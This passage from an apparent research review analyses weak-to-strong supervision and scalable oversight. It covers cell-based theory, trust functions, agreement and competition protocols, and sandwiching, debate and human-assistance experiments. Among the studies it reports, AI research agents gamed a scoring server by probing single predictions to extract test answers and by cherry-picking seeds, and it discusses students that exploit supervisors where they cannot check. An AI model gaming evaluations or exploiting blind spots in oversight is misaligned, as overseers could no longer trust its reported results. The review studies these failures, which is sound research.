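A related theorem has the same limitation. Alur and colleagues prove that if the functions in F are binary and, in each cell, one of them accounts for everything the expert knows about the truth, then the covariance is at most √(α/2) in absolute value, or about 0.07 for α = 0.01. A larger covariance therefore means that the expert has knowledge F cannot supply. For a student, it would establish ability, but not whether the student's answers use that ability for or against the supervisor.

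Another short deduction estimates how many true outcomes would settle the sign. Take a balanced cell on which the student also answers 1 half the time, and suppose it is right on a share 1/2 + η or 1/2 − η of the inputs. Its covariance with the truth is η/2 or −η/2, so the guaranteed gain is η². Draw n inputs from the cell at random, obtain their true answers, and trust the student if it was right on more than half. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one, limits the probability of choosing the wrong sign to e^(−2nη²). To get all the signs right in K cells with 95% confidence, it is enough to have

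n = ln(20K) / (2η²) outcomes in each cell.

| Student's accuracy in each cell | Outcomes for one cell | Outcomes for 40 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or 25% | 24 | 2,160 |
| 60% or 40% | 150 | 13,400 |
| 55% or 45% | 600 | 53,480 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative count, and about half as many outcomes would often be enough for a single cell. One outcome is enough to tell the correct student from the inverted one, because one is always right and the other always wrong. The number of outcomes needed rises as the possible gain shrinks. When the student could reduce the squared error by 0.01, as in the second row, finding out whether it does takes on the order of a hundred outcomes per cell.

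The formula depends on the number of cells, not the size of the student. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) shows how much that number matters. It used data on 2,893 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract to test whether physicians' admission decisions carried information that a standard risk score lacked. Grouping patients who matched on all nine inputs to the score produced 669 groups, with an average of about four patients each. With only four outcomes per group, even a physician who is right three times out of four would look worse than chance in one group out of twenty, or more than 30 groups. Requiring only that shallow decision trees be unable to tell the patients in a group apart reduced the number of groups to seven. If these were balanced and equal in size, each would hold about 413 patients, enough to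 find the sign for any physician who is right at least 58% of the time.

Coarser cells require fewer outcomes but can hide what the student is doing. A student that is right on one half of a cell and inverted on the other has a covariance of zero over the whole cell, so it looks useless. If the supervisor can recognize the halves, it can avoid this by treating them as separate cells, but it then needs more outcomes.

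The estimate also assumes a random sample of the cell. But people can often learn the true answer only for some kinds of question, such as forecasts that resolve within a month. A student that has learned to recognize those questions could answer them correctly and serve another objective on the rest. More outcomes of the same kind would then make people more confident in an estimate with the wrong sign.

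### Getting more out of imperfect labels

Researchers can use true labels to learn which weak labels to trust, instead of using them to judge the student directly. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict, from a weak model's internal state as it finishes an answer, whether that answer is right. They train the network on questions with known answers, then apply it to a different set without known answers. The student learns only from the weak labels with the highest scores.

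Training on the selected labels came close to training on true labels. On multiple-choice questions, a weak model with 0.6 billion parameters was right 53% of the time, but about 98% of the labels selected from it were correct. The students improved 93–104% as much as they would have with the same number of true labels, compared with 71–87% for randomly chosen weak labels. This measure uses the untrained student as its baseline, unlike the performance gap recovered, which uses the supervisor. On chess puzzles, a 14-billion-parameter student reached 44.1%, compared with 39.9% when trained on true labels. Using each student as the next one's supervisor raised the score to 48.2%.

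Filtering made less difference in mathematics. The weak model solved only 4% of the competition problems used for testing, but an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its unfiltered labels still recovered 84% of the improvement that training on true labels gave. Filtering raised this to 91%, so most of the gain evidently did not depend on knowing which labels were right.

The method needs labeled questions in the same format as the new ones, and its predictions get worse when the format changes, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. Uzunoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that it is of limited use where no true answers exist.

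The theory of cells also suggests that a trust function in F can do little more than help decide whether to trust a cell as a whole. Suppose the supervisor answers 1 throughout a cell. Its answer is right exactly where the truth is 1, so a score that separated right answers from wrong ones would also predict the truth. But a trust function in F has covariance of at most ε with the truth inside the cell. Filtering by trust should remove avoidable mistakes, though like filtering by confidence, it should also leave out the hardest inputs.

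The chess results fit this account, since the filter favored easier puzzles, but that was not its only effect. When the team chose random labels with the same mix of difficulty, the two smaller students recovered part of the filter's advantage and the two larger ones recovered none. A student trained on filtered labels still has to answer the omitted questions, and the filter gives no information about whether those answers are good.

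Uzunoğlu and colleagues also describe how to choose the cutoff with a small set of true labels from the new task. If a share r of the n weak labels checked above the cutoff are wrong, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate among all weak labels above the cutoff is at most r + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, keeping this limit below 10% requires 150 checked labels even if none is wrong. In the paper's example, a 10% limit left 16% of the weak labels for training.

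A different approach starts from knowledge of how the labels go wrong. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* covers several cases in which this makes up for missing labels. In one, there is a sample of confirmed positives, such as patients with a diagnosis, and a sample of people whose status is unknown. For any test f and predictor h,

E[f(x) · (y − h(x))] = π · E[f(x) | y = 1] − E[f(x) · h(x)],

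where π is the share of positives in the population. Confirmed positives are enough to estimate the first average on the right, and unlabeled inputs are enough for the second. No confirmed negatives are necessary, but π must be known, or estimated beforehand, and the confirmed positives must be typical of all positives. With a finite set of tests, the sampling error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

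In another case there are no labeled examples, only two unlabeled samples with different, known shares of positives. Each sample gives one equation relating the rates at which a test accepts positives and negatives, so the two equations together can be solved for both rates.

It is tempting to treat the inputs that a weak supervisor labels 1 and those it labels 0 as the two samples. A small calculation shows what goes wrong. In the three-bit task, let the supervisor answer 1 when g = 0 and copy b when g = 1. The true answer is 1 for 5/6 of the inputs it labels 1, and for 1/2 of those it labels 0. Let f be the test that accepts when b = 1. It accepts 2/3 of the inputs in the first sample and none in the second. If P and N are the test's acceptance rates on true positives and true negatives, the method solves

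(5/6)P + (1/6)N = 2/3 and (1/2)P + (1/2)N = 0,

which gives P = 1 and N = −1. Both rates are really 1/2, and a negative rate is impossible.

The equations assume that positive inputs have the same distribution in both samples, so that labeling errors are random within each class. This supervisor's errors depend on b, and the method wrongly attributes that dependence to the true labels. The nonsensical answer reveals the problem here, but a milder dependence could produce rates that look plausible and are still wrong. The general theorem in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* allows corrections that vary with the input, but using them requires knowing how the error rate varies, which for a weak supervisor amounts to knowing where it is wrong.

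### Help that splits the cells

A supervisor with better tools can run more tests, which enlarges F and can split cells that used to look uniform. The theorem about experts implies that if a new test has covariance c with the truth on some cell, the best linear use of it lowers the squared error there by at least 4c². A tool that computed a XOR b would split the hard cell of the three-bit task into one cell where every answer is 1 and one where every answer is 0.

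A larger class still has hard inputs. A supervisor that can read any two bits can't predict the XOR of three fair coin flips better than chance, just as a supervisor that can read only one bit can't predict the XOR of two. Better tools let a supervisor check more, but the same question remains about how the student behaves where the supervisor can't check.

The source of the help also matters. Either of the two students could offer its own answer as the new test, and this would split the hard cell perfectly, but the supervisor would not know which half contained the 1s. Help from the student enlarges F only if the supervisor can check it, as it could check reported values of a and b against the input. Otherwise the supervisor needs at least one true outcome to label the halves.

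### Reaching agreement

A supervisor and a strong model could also exchange opinions instead of one grading the other. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studies a person and a model who predict a new outcome each day from different information. For example, a doctor can examine the patient, while the model has seen many more records. They take turns stating a probability, and each may revise it after hearing the other's. The conversation ends when two successive predictions are within ε of each other, and then both learn the outcome.

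The theorem requires each party's predictions to meet a slightly stronger condition than ordinary calibration. On the days when one party predicts v just after the other has predicted v′, the average outcome must be v. If both parties meet this condition, they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days, and their final predictions on those days have a lower squared error than either party's first predictions.

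The reason is the same squared-error argument that limits the number of updates when constructing a stand-in. When a calibrated party moves from the other's probability v′ to its own probability v, the average squared error falls by (v − v′)², which is more than ε² if they still disagree. The error starts at no more than 1, so the share of days on which they still disagree, summed over all rounds, is at most 1/ε². Within 1/(ε²δ) rounds, the share in a single round must therefore fall to δ or less. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds. If the two state their preferred action instead of a probability, and only have to agree on what to do, the limit is 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds.

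The protocol works with any model, because an efficient algorithm can use the outcome revealed at the end of each day to adjust the model's predictions until they meet the condition. An inverted student would be wrong from the first day, and the algorithm would soon correct its predictions. Without outcomes, the algorithm can't make these adjustments. The theorem has a version for a single conversation with no earlier outcomes, but it requires both parties to reason perfectly from the same correct prior beliefs, which is a strong assumption about a student whose honesty is in question.

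The parties can also agree without pooling what they know. Suppose that in the three-bit task the person can read g and a, and the model can read g and b. When g = 1, both predict 1/2. They are both calibrated and agree at once, although together they have enough information to compute the answer. Collina and colleagues point to separate work on when agreement does combine everyone's information.

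### Competition among models

If no single model is trustworthy, several untrustworthy ones might keep each other in check. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical models whose goals each include patients' health but also favor one drug company's products. Each drug has one maker, so a bias toward one company's drugs is a bias against the other companies' drugs, and the average of the models' goals is the doctor's goal.

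The general condition is that some weighted average of the models' goals, plus a constant, comes within ε of the user's goal for every action and every state of the world, though no individual model has to come close. Each provider commits to a way of conversing, knowing that the user will respond to it. The theorems describe the equilibria, where no provider can do better by changing only its own model.

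In the version with the fewest assumptions, the user evaluates every model and then uses only the one that serves her best. In any equilibrium, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model. Suppose she did worse than that. Switching her to the aligned model would then raise the weighted average of the providers' utilities along with her own, so at least one provider would gain. That provider could offer the aligned model itself, and the user would choose it, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

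In the two other versions, the user talks to all the models before acting. One assumes that an aligned model could lead her to the best action given everything she and the models know. The other assumes only that an aligned model could teach her roughly how good each action is, but she must also report her beliefs truthfully and choose her action with some randomness. In both versions, she does about as well in every equilibrium as she would with an aligned model.

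Collina and colleagues tested the condition on the models' goals by writing one prompt to represent a person's values and having a language model rephrase it 100 times. They then used each version to rate 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted combination of the rephrased versions matched the original much better than any single version did. The same held for film ratings and for opinion polls of real people. The rephrased prompts started from the right values and strayed from them in various directions, which made the condition more likely to hold.

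Models trained on the same kind of feedback could all deviate from the user's goal in the same direction. If model i's goal is the user's goal plus bᵢ times some side objective, a weighted average cancels the side objective only if some of the bᵢ are negative. When every model is rewarded for pleasing a human grader, every bᵢ is positive. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which is a reason to worry about this.

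Competition also requires that the user can tell how well each model serves her. A supervisor limited to F could not choose between the correct student and the inverted one, so the provider of the inverted student would lose nothing by keeping it. Evaluating the models on the true outcomes of a moderate number of cases would fix this. If a model's value to the user is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 1,060 randomly chosen cases are enough to pick, with 95% confidence, a model within 0.1 of the best of five.

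### Modeling what the supervisor believes

If developers know how a supervisor misreads a situation, they may be able to learn what she wants even from mistaken feedback. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that a person's rating is a sum over features of what she sees, where each feature contributes how strongly she believes it to be present multiplied by how much she likes it. The developers know which features she considers and what she believes about each case, but they have to infer her likes and dislikes from the ratings.

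One of their examples concerns code written by an AI system. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the reviewer values working code at +2 and a security flaw at −5. She misses the flaw in a working program and rates it +2. If she never notices a flaw in any program, her ratings contain no information about how much she dislikes flaws. A reward function that gave the system a higher score for adding flaws would fit her feedback perfectly.

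Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as the set of all changes to the values of the AI system's possible behaviors that would not change any of the reviewer's ratings. In the example, one more observation removes it. If she also sees a working program with a flaw she notices, she rates it −3, and the difference between her two ratings shows that the flaw counts for −5. The developers can then assign −3 to the first program too, although she still believes it is fine. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible behavior are a weighted sum, with positive or negative weights, of the features she believes she sees in some set of observations.

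This would let developers penalize exploitation that the supervisor cannot see, but only if they know that the first program has a flaw. The theory takes the true features of every behavior as given. In the three-bit task, the supervisor clearly wants right answers but doesn't know the value of a XOR b. A perfect model of her beliefs would show only that she thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely.

Lang and Forré prove that the developers do not need an exact model of the supervisor. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the exact one can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. A broader model may leave more ambiguity than the exact one, so the second condition can fail even where exact knowledge of the supervisor's beliefs would have been enough. Lang and Forré propose the internal features of large pretrained models as a possible source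 for such a model, but they have not yet tested this in an experiment. Those features might well represent both a flaw in a program and a reviewer's belief that the program is sound. The developers would have to tell the two apart, and they would have no labeled examples for flaws that no reviewer has ever noticed.

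## What the theory predicts about sandwiching experiments, and what they found

In sandwiching experiments, researchers withhold the true answers so they can later check how a student or an assisted person did on questions the supervisor could not judge. The theory of cells implies several things about how these experiments should turn out. Most of the results came before these deductions, so the deductions are not forecasts, but in some cases researchers had written down the same expectation before they ran the experiment.

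### Five predictions

1. A student should gain most where its features make the task easy to find and the supervisor's errors look like noise to it.
2. It should gain less as more of the supervisor's error follows a pattern that it can represent.
3. Help should let a supervisor outperform the model it oversees only if the help splits cells.
4. A high performance gap recovered (PGR) in an experiment without a side objective should be weak evidence about exploitation.
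5. Methods that researchers tune on true labels should score better than a supervisor without those labels could make them score.

If a linear student's class contains the truth and weak labels are unlimited, one formula gives the PGR whether the supervisor's errors are noise or follow a pattern. When a share ρ of the supervisor's squared error lies inside the student class, the student inherits exactly that share. A student trained on true labels makes no errors, so the PGR is 1 − ρ when computed with squared error instead of accuracy. In the three-bit task, the student that could only scale the true answer inherited a sixth of its supervisor's error, for a PGR of 0.83.

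A person who sees a model's answers to yes-or-no questions does best to accept them all if the model is right 75% of the time and none of the person's tests can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Reversing a random 10% of the answers would make 7.5% of them wrong and correct 2.5%, lowering accuracy by 5 points. To beat the model, the person needs a test that shows where it goes wrong. Help can also improve the results of a person who isn't yet using all the tests in F by prompting them to run one, so not every improvement means that a cell has split.

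The five-bit version of the task shows why we can learn so little about exploitation from PGR measured without a side objective. A student that computes a XOR b has a PGR of 1 before a side objective is added. Adding a strong side objective that takes over when g = 1 leaves the PGR at 1 if the objective agrees with the truth, but lowers it to 0 if the objective is unrelated to the truth and to −1 if the objective opposes the truth.

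For tuning, *Accuracy Is Not Value* adds a second supervisor to its example with three coins. The first supervisor still answers 2p + q + r, the second answers −2p + q − r, and the student can use only p and q. The best mixture gives the first supervisor 5/8 of the weight if the truth is p/2 + r, and 3/8 if the truth is −(p/2 + r). In either case, an even split has a squared error 0.25 higher than the best mixture, and no method can guarantee a smaller gap without true answers. But one score against true answers is enough to tell which case holds, because a student trained on the 5/8 mixture has a squared error of 2 in the first case and 3 in the second.

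### OpenAI's results from 2023

Burns and colleagues measured PGR for plain fine-tuning on weak labels, which they call naive, and for several additions to it.

| Task | Naive training | Most successful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, smallest supervisor and largest student | about 0.25 | nearly 0.8, with the confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 for the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps in ability | higher, with bootstrapping |
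| Reward modeling | about 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 higher, with extra training on the conversations |

In bootstrapping, a small model labels data for a somewhat larger one, which then labels data for the next. The team used two intermediate model sizes. Bootstrapping helped most with the largest student models on chess, but early trials showed little benefit on the language tasks and none on reward modeling.

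The team added the extra training for reward modeling to test whether a more prominent concept is easier to elicit. They trained models to produce the conversations in the dataset, including the replies people had ranked worst, without revealing the rankings. PGR rose even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so training on them may have given the student an unusually good understanding of the task.

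Another measurement concerns what a student represents rather than what it answers. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with true labels on the base model's final activations gave the right answer 72% of the time. After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, a new classifier trained the same way reached 78%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the right answer easier to extract from the activations, but reaching 78% still required true labels to train the classifier.

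The team also checked whether students needed to have seen answers during pretraining. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise image models pretrained on unlabeled pictures. The students still became considerably more accurate than AlexNet, so good features from pretraining were enough.

The chess results are harder to explain. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, although it rose on the language tasks. The theory could account for this if larger students can more easily represent a weak chess player's mistakes, but nobody has measured whether they can. Burns and colleagues also do not explain why reward modeling went so much worse than the language tasks.

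### Claude agents as researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days, reached 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

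Several of their methods rely on what the student already represents. One of them, which reached a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's activations for a direction that gives consistent answers when the two replies swap places. The weak labels are then needed only to determine the direction's sign, as in the theory of pretraining.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how the supervisor's error rate varies with the input. It then revises the weak labels by combining them with the student's predictions from before training. Since it has no true labels, it relies on those predictions to identify the supervisor's mistakes. Where the student and supervisor make the same mistake, the revised label will probably repeat it.

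In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 at judging solutions to math problems and 0.47 at judging code, still twice the human-tuned baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues point out that the second method depends heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code. This fits the prediction about salience, although the explanation came after the result.

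A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system improved accuracy by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. In its announcement, Anthropic describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but in their own account the researchers identify it as the label-revising method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The result is little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Sonnet's untrained preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The team had asked only for a one-letter choice and suspects that a better way of asking would have drawn out stronger preferences.

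### What the scoring server revealed

The researchers removed all labels for the training and test questions from the agents' workspaces. However, an agent could submit predictions for the test questions to a server any number of times, and the server returned their PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, data used to choose among methods. The test set included questions from sources other than those of the training data, but the agents could use those scores too.

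A real supervisor has no such server, because every score contains information about the true answers. On a yes-or-no test with N questions, changing one prediction moves the PGR up or down by

1 / (N · (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)).

With 1,000 questions and a gap of 20 points, the change is 0.005, and its direction reveals the right answer to that question. Agents discovered this trick and used it on the five questions they were least sure of. In another case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one. Limiting submissions stopped such behavior only when the limit was extreme, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

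Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up. But an agent that follows the rules still learns from each score which ideas to pursue. Luck in choosing the best score can account for only a small part of the result. If 100 equally good runs had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best would on average be about 0.13 too high. The agents improved on the human baseline by 0.74. The score of 0.94 on math also suggests that much of the gain was real, since the agents had developed the method on chat data. But the researchers allowed further tuning of its settings on the new tasks, and a supervisor without true answers would have to choose those settings some other way.

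To find out how much the server contributed, researchers could run the same agents without scores, let them choose a final method using only the weak labels, and score that method once. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against true answers many times, but they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks during development. Their comparison of stopping times is still the clearest measurement of this advantage.

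The agents' behavior is evidence about exploitation. They were rewarded for a high score whether it came from a good training method or a leak in the test. On math problems, one agent ignored the supervisor and chose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs against tests. The harder questions meant to test generalization did not expose high-scoring shortcuts, because the shortcuts worked on those questions too. None of the researchers had predicted the hacks.

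### People as supervisors

When the supervisors are people, researchers can test whether help lets them do better than they would by accepting the model's answers. Bowman and colleagues ran the first such trial with a 52-billion-parameter chatbot. Participants answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, or had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story.

Later studies used larger groups. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) asked two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. In one experiment, 192 people chatted with a model. In another, 106 people read a model's answer and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had people check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu,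 Dahmani and colleagues) tested more than 420 people on nine datasets, which included long documents and attempts at deception.

| Questions | People alone | Model alone | People with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues: exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Bowman and colleagues: timed reading | 49% | 67% | 77% |
| Recchia and colleagues: chat | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues: online research | 73% | 75% | 74% |
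| Jain and colleagues: sentences where the AI was unsure | 69% | 60.5% | 73% |
| Xu and colleagues: questions where the AI was unsure | 28% | 38% | 38% |

Bowman and colleagues' participants beat the model by about 10 points. On the reading task, they often asked it for a quotation and looked for that quotation in the story, a test they could not have run in time without help. The exam results may have a simpler explanation. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model on an exam question were less likely to answer it correctly. They suggest that participants answered on their own when they knew the subject and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

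The trial was also easier than real supervision in some ways. Participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. The researchers also left out two participants, one from each group of five, because they outperformed the model without help. Even so, when the group's combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

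Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that most participants did not know, and participants did worse than if they had accepted every answer from the model. Showing them arguments for both choices helped when the model was wrong, but did not significantly raise their overall accuracy. In the online experiment, the half of participants who also received research questions written by the model were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who saw only the model's answer. Ten other people who had web search but no AI did about as well. Research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. A supervisor can therefore have a useful test and still not run it, or run it only to confirm what they already believe.

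Jain and colleagues varied the kind of help people received. Search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences the AI judged correctly, and made no clear difference on sentences it misjudged (64%, compared with 62% without help). When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right on 84–86% of the sentences it judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unassisted people on those it misjudged. We would expect this if a quotation gives people something to check while a verdict mostly moves them toward the AI's answer. In a later round, after raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made raters less accurate.

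The team also combined people and AI by using the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and a majority vote of people otherwise. This raised accuracy over all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people saw the evidence. But the team chose 0.62 because it gave some of the highest accuracy on those same sentences, and they needed true labels to measure that. Xu and colleagues chose their cutoffs on one part of the data and measured accuracy on the rest. Their combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The tasks also differed, so the choice of cutoff may explain only part of why the first gain was larger.

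In Xu and colleagues' data, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying them. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI's first choice was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant. Dividing questions into smaller ones helped with reading and fact-finding but failed completely on detecting deception, probably because the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation rather than the speaker's honesty.

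### Debate and assigned falsehoods

Debate experiments deliberately add a side objective, because one of the two debaters has to defend a wrong answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about obscure scientific and technical developments, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Accuracy did not improve in consultancy, a format in which a single model argues for an assigned answer.

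Judges who start below 50% on a two-choice question are making avoidable mistakes, since guessing would do better. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, for which 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance. The debate clearly moved people away from false beliefs, but this result doesn't establish that it let them judge questions they previously could not. A vote weighted by confidence reached 65.3%, which is stronger evidence. With AI models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

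Carro and colleagues' summary of earlier work fits the prediction about help. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Without such an advantage, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that in earlier consultancies with people, many of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. These consultants exploited human supervisors, but the experimenters had assigned them the wrong answers to defend, so the result shows what a model can do under instruction, not what training would lead it to do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) removes forced advocacy from its consultancy, so its comparison measures the value of a critic rather than the harm of making a consultant defend a wrong answer.

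Nearly all of these experiments use questions with a fixed answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) comes closer to Cotra's original design. In it, non-experts guide a model as it writes the requirements for a software product, and an expert judges the document. Researchers would have to decide what counts as the truth in such work before they could look for cells.

### How the predictions fared

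| Prediction | Evidence | Stated before the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger gains on salient tasks | Supported on language tasks and reward modeling; the chess trend is unexplained | Yes, for the extra training in reward modeling |
| Smaller gains from patterned errors | Supported with small models; untested with human labels | Partly, as a hypothesis in the paper that tested it |
| Help must split cells | Consistent with the human studies; not tested directly | No |
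| High PGR is weak evidence about exploitation | Not tested directly | Yes, in 2022 |
| Tuning on true labels inflates scores | Supported for stopping times; the size is unknown for the agents' methods | Yes, in 2023 |

Experiments with artificially flipped labels and added noise provide most of the support for the prediction about patterned errors. The warning about exploitation goes back to *Artificial sandwiching*, Samuel Bowman's 2022 proposal for experiments without people. A commenter agreed with him that such experiments should include some real misalignment, not just a difference in ability. Burns and colleagues then left optimizing against a weakly supervised reward model to future work. Students in the deception-score experiments lost right answers when trained toward a conflicting goal, but nobody has measured whether methods with a higher PGR protect against this.

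None of the predictions has been contradicted, but the one about help is too easy to satisfy. Whenever help works, one can say afterwards that it must have split a cell or prompted a test the person had neglected. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to identify the cells before seeing who gains.

### A direct test

None of the studies above estimated its supervisor's cells. An experiment that did could use a small model as the supervisor and a task with plenty of true answers:

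1. Build a stand-in for the truth from models of the supervisor's size, trained on true answers. Stop when repeated attempts find no such model that predicts the remaining error on fresh data, then group the inputs by their predicted value.
2. Train the supervisor on separate data, and have it label a new set of inputs for the student.
3. Train copies of one student on these labels alone, and others on the same labels plus a side objective. Train one more on true labels to measure the ceiling.
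4. On new inputs with true answers, measure in each cell how far the student shifts the average answer, how its answers covary with the truth, and what share of the supervisor's answers it corrects or spoils.

The side objective should be unrelated to the truth. The student should be able to learn it, but models of the supervisor's size should be unable to predict what it rewards within a cell. Half of the copies trained with this objective should also face a penalty whenever a model of the supervisor's size can distinguish their answers from tosses of a coin with the cell's bias. This penalty approximates a supervisor that runs all of its tests.

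The flip argument can be used to check the cells before any student is trained. The supervisor grades the true answers in a balanced cell, then grades the same answers reversed. If no test in F can detect more than ε, the two grades should differ by at most 4ε. A clearly larger difference would mean that the search had missed a test. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose a score of this general kind, which measures how much an oversight method favors truth-telling over deception.

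If departures are mostly corrections, the student's answers should covary positively with the truth inside the cells, and adding the side objective should barely change that covariance. If departures are mostly exploitation, the covariance should fall to around zero or below, while the average answer in each cell hardly changes. For copies that pass the supervisor's tests, errors should stay below the earlier limit of 2b + ε, which allows many losses in balanced cells but few in lopsided ones.

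A rival explanation is that a side objective changes whichever answers the student was least sure of. Researchers could test this by taking inputs on which the student trained without the side objective was equally confident, and comparing those from balanced cells with those from lopsided ones. If the losses were equally common in both, the cells would explain nothing beyond what the student's confidence already explains.

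Suppose the students trained with and without the side objective disagree on 20% of the inputs in a cell, and their accuracies differ by 5 points. To detect this difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, the experiment would need true answers for about 620 inputs per cell, or 6,200 for ten cells. Correcting for testing ten cells at once would require somewhat more, and several training runs per condition would show how much the results vary by chance.

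The same design could test the effect of giving the supervisor a new tool. Researchers would use true answers to see which cells the tool splits, and predict that accuracy will rise only in those cells. When the supervisors are people, researchers cannot list every test in F, but they could record many small judgments about each question, such as whether a quotation supports a claim. In the fact-checking task, they could then check whether quotations help mainly on the sentences where those judgments separate true and false claims that unassisted raters cannot tell apart.
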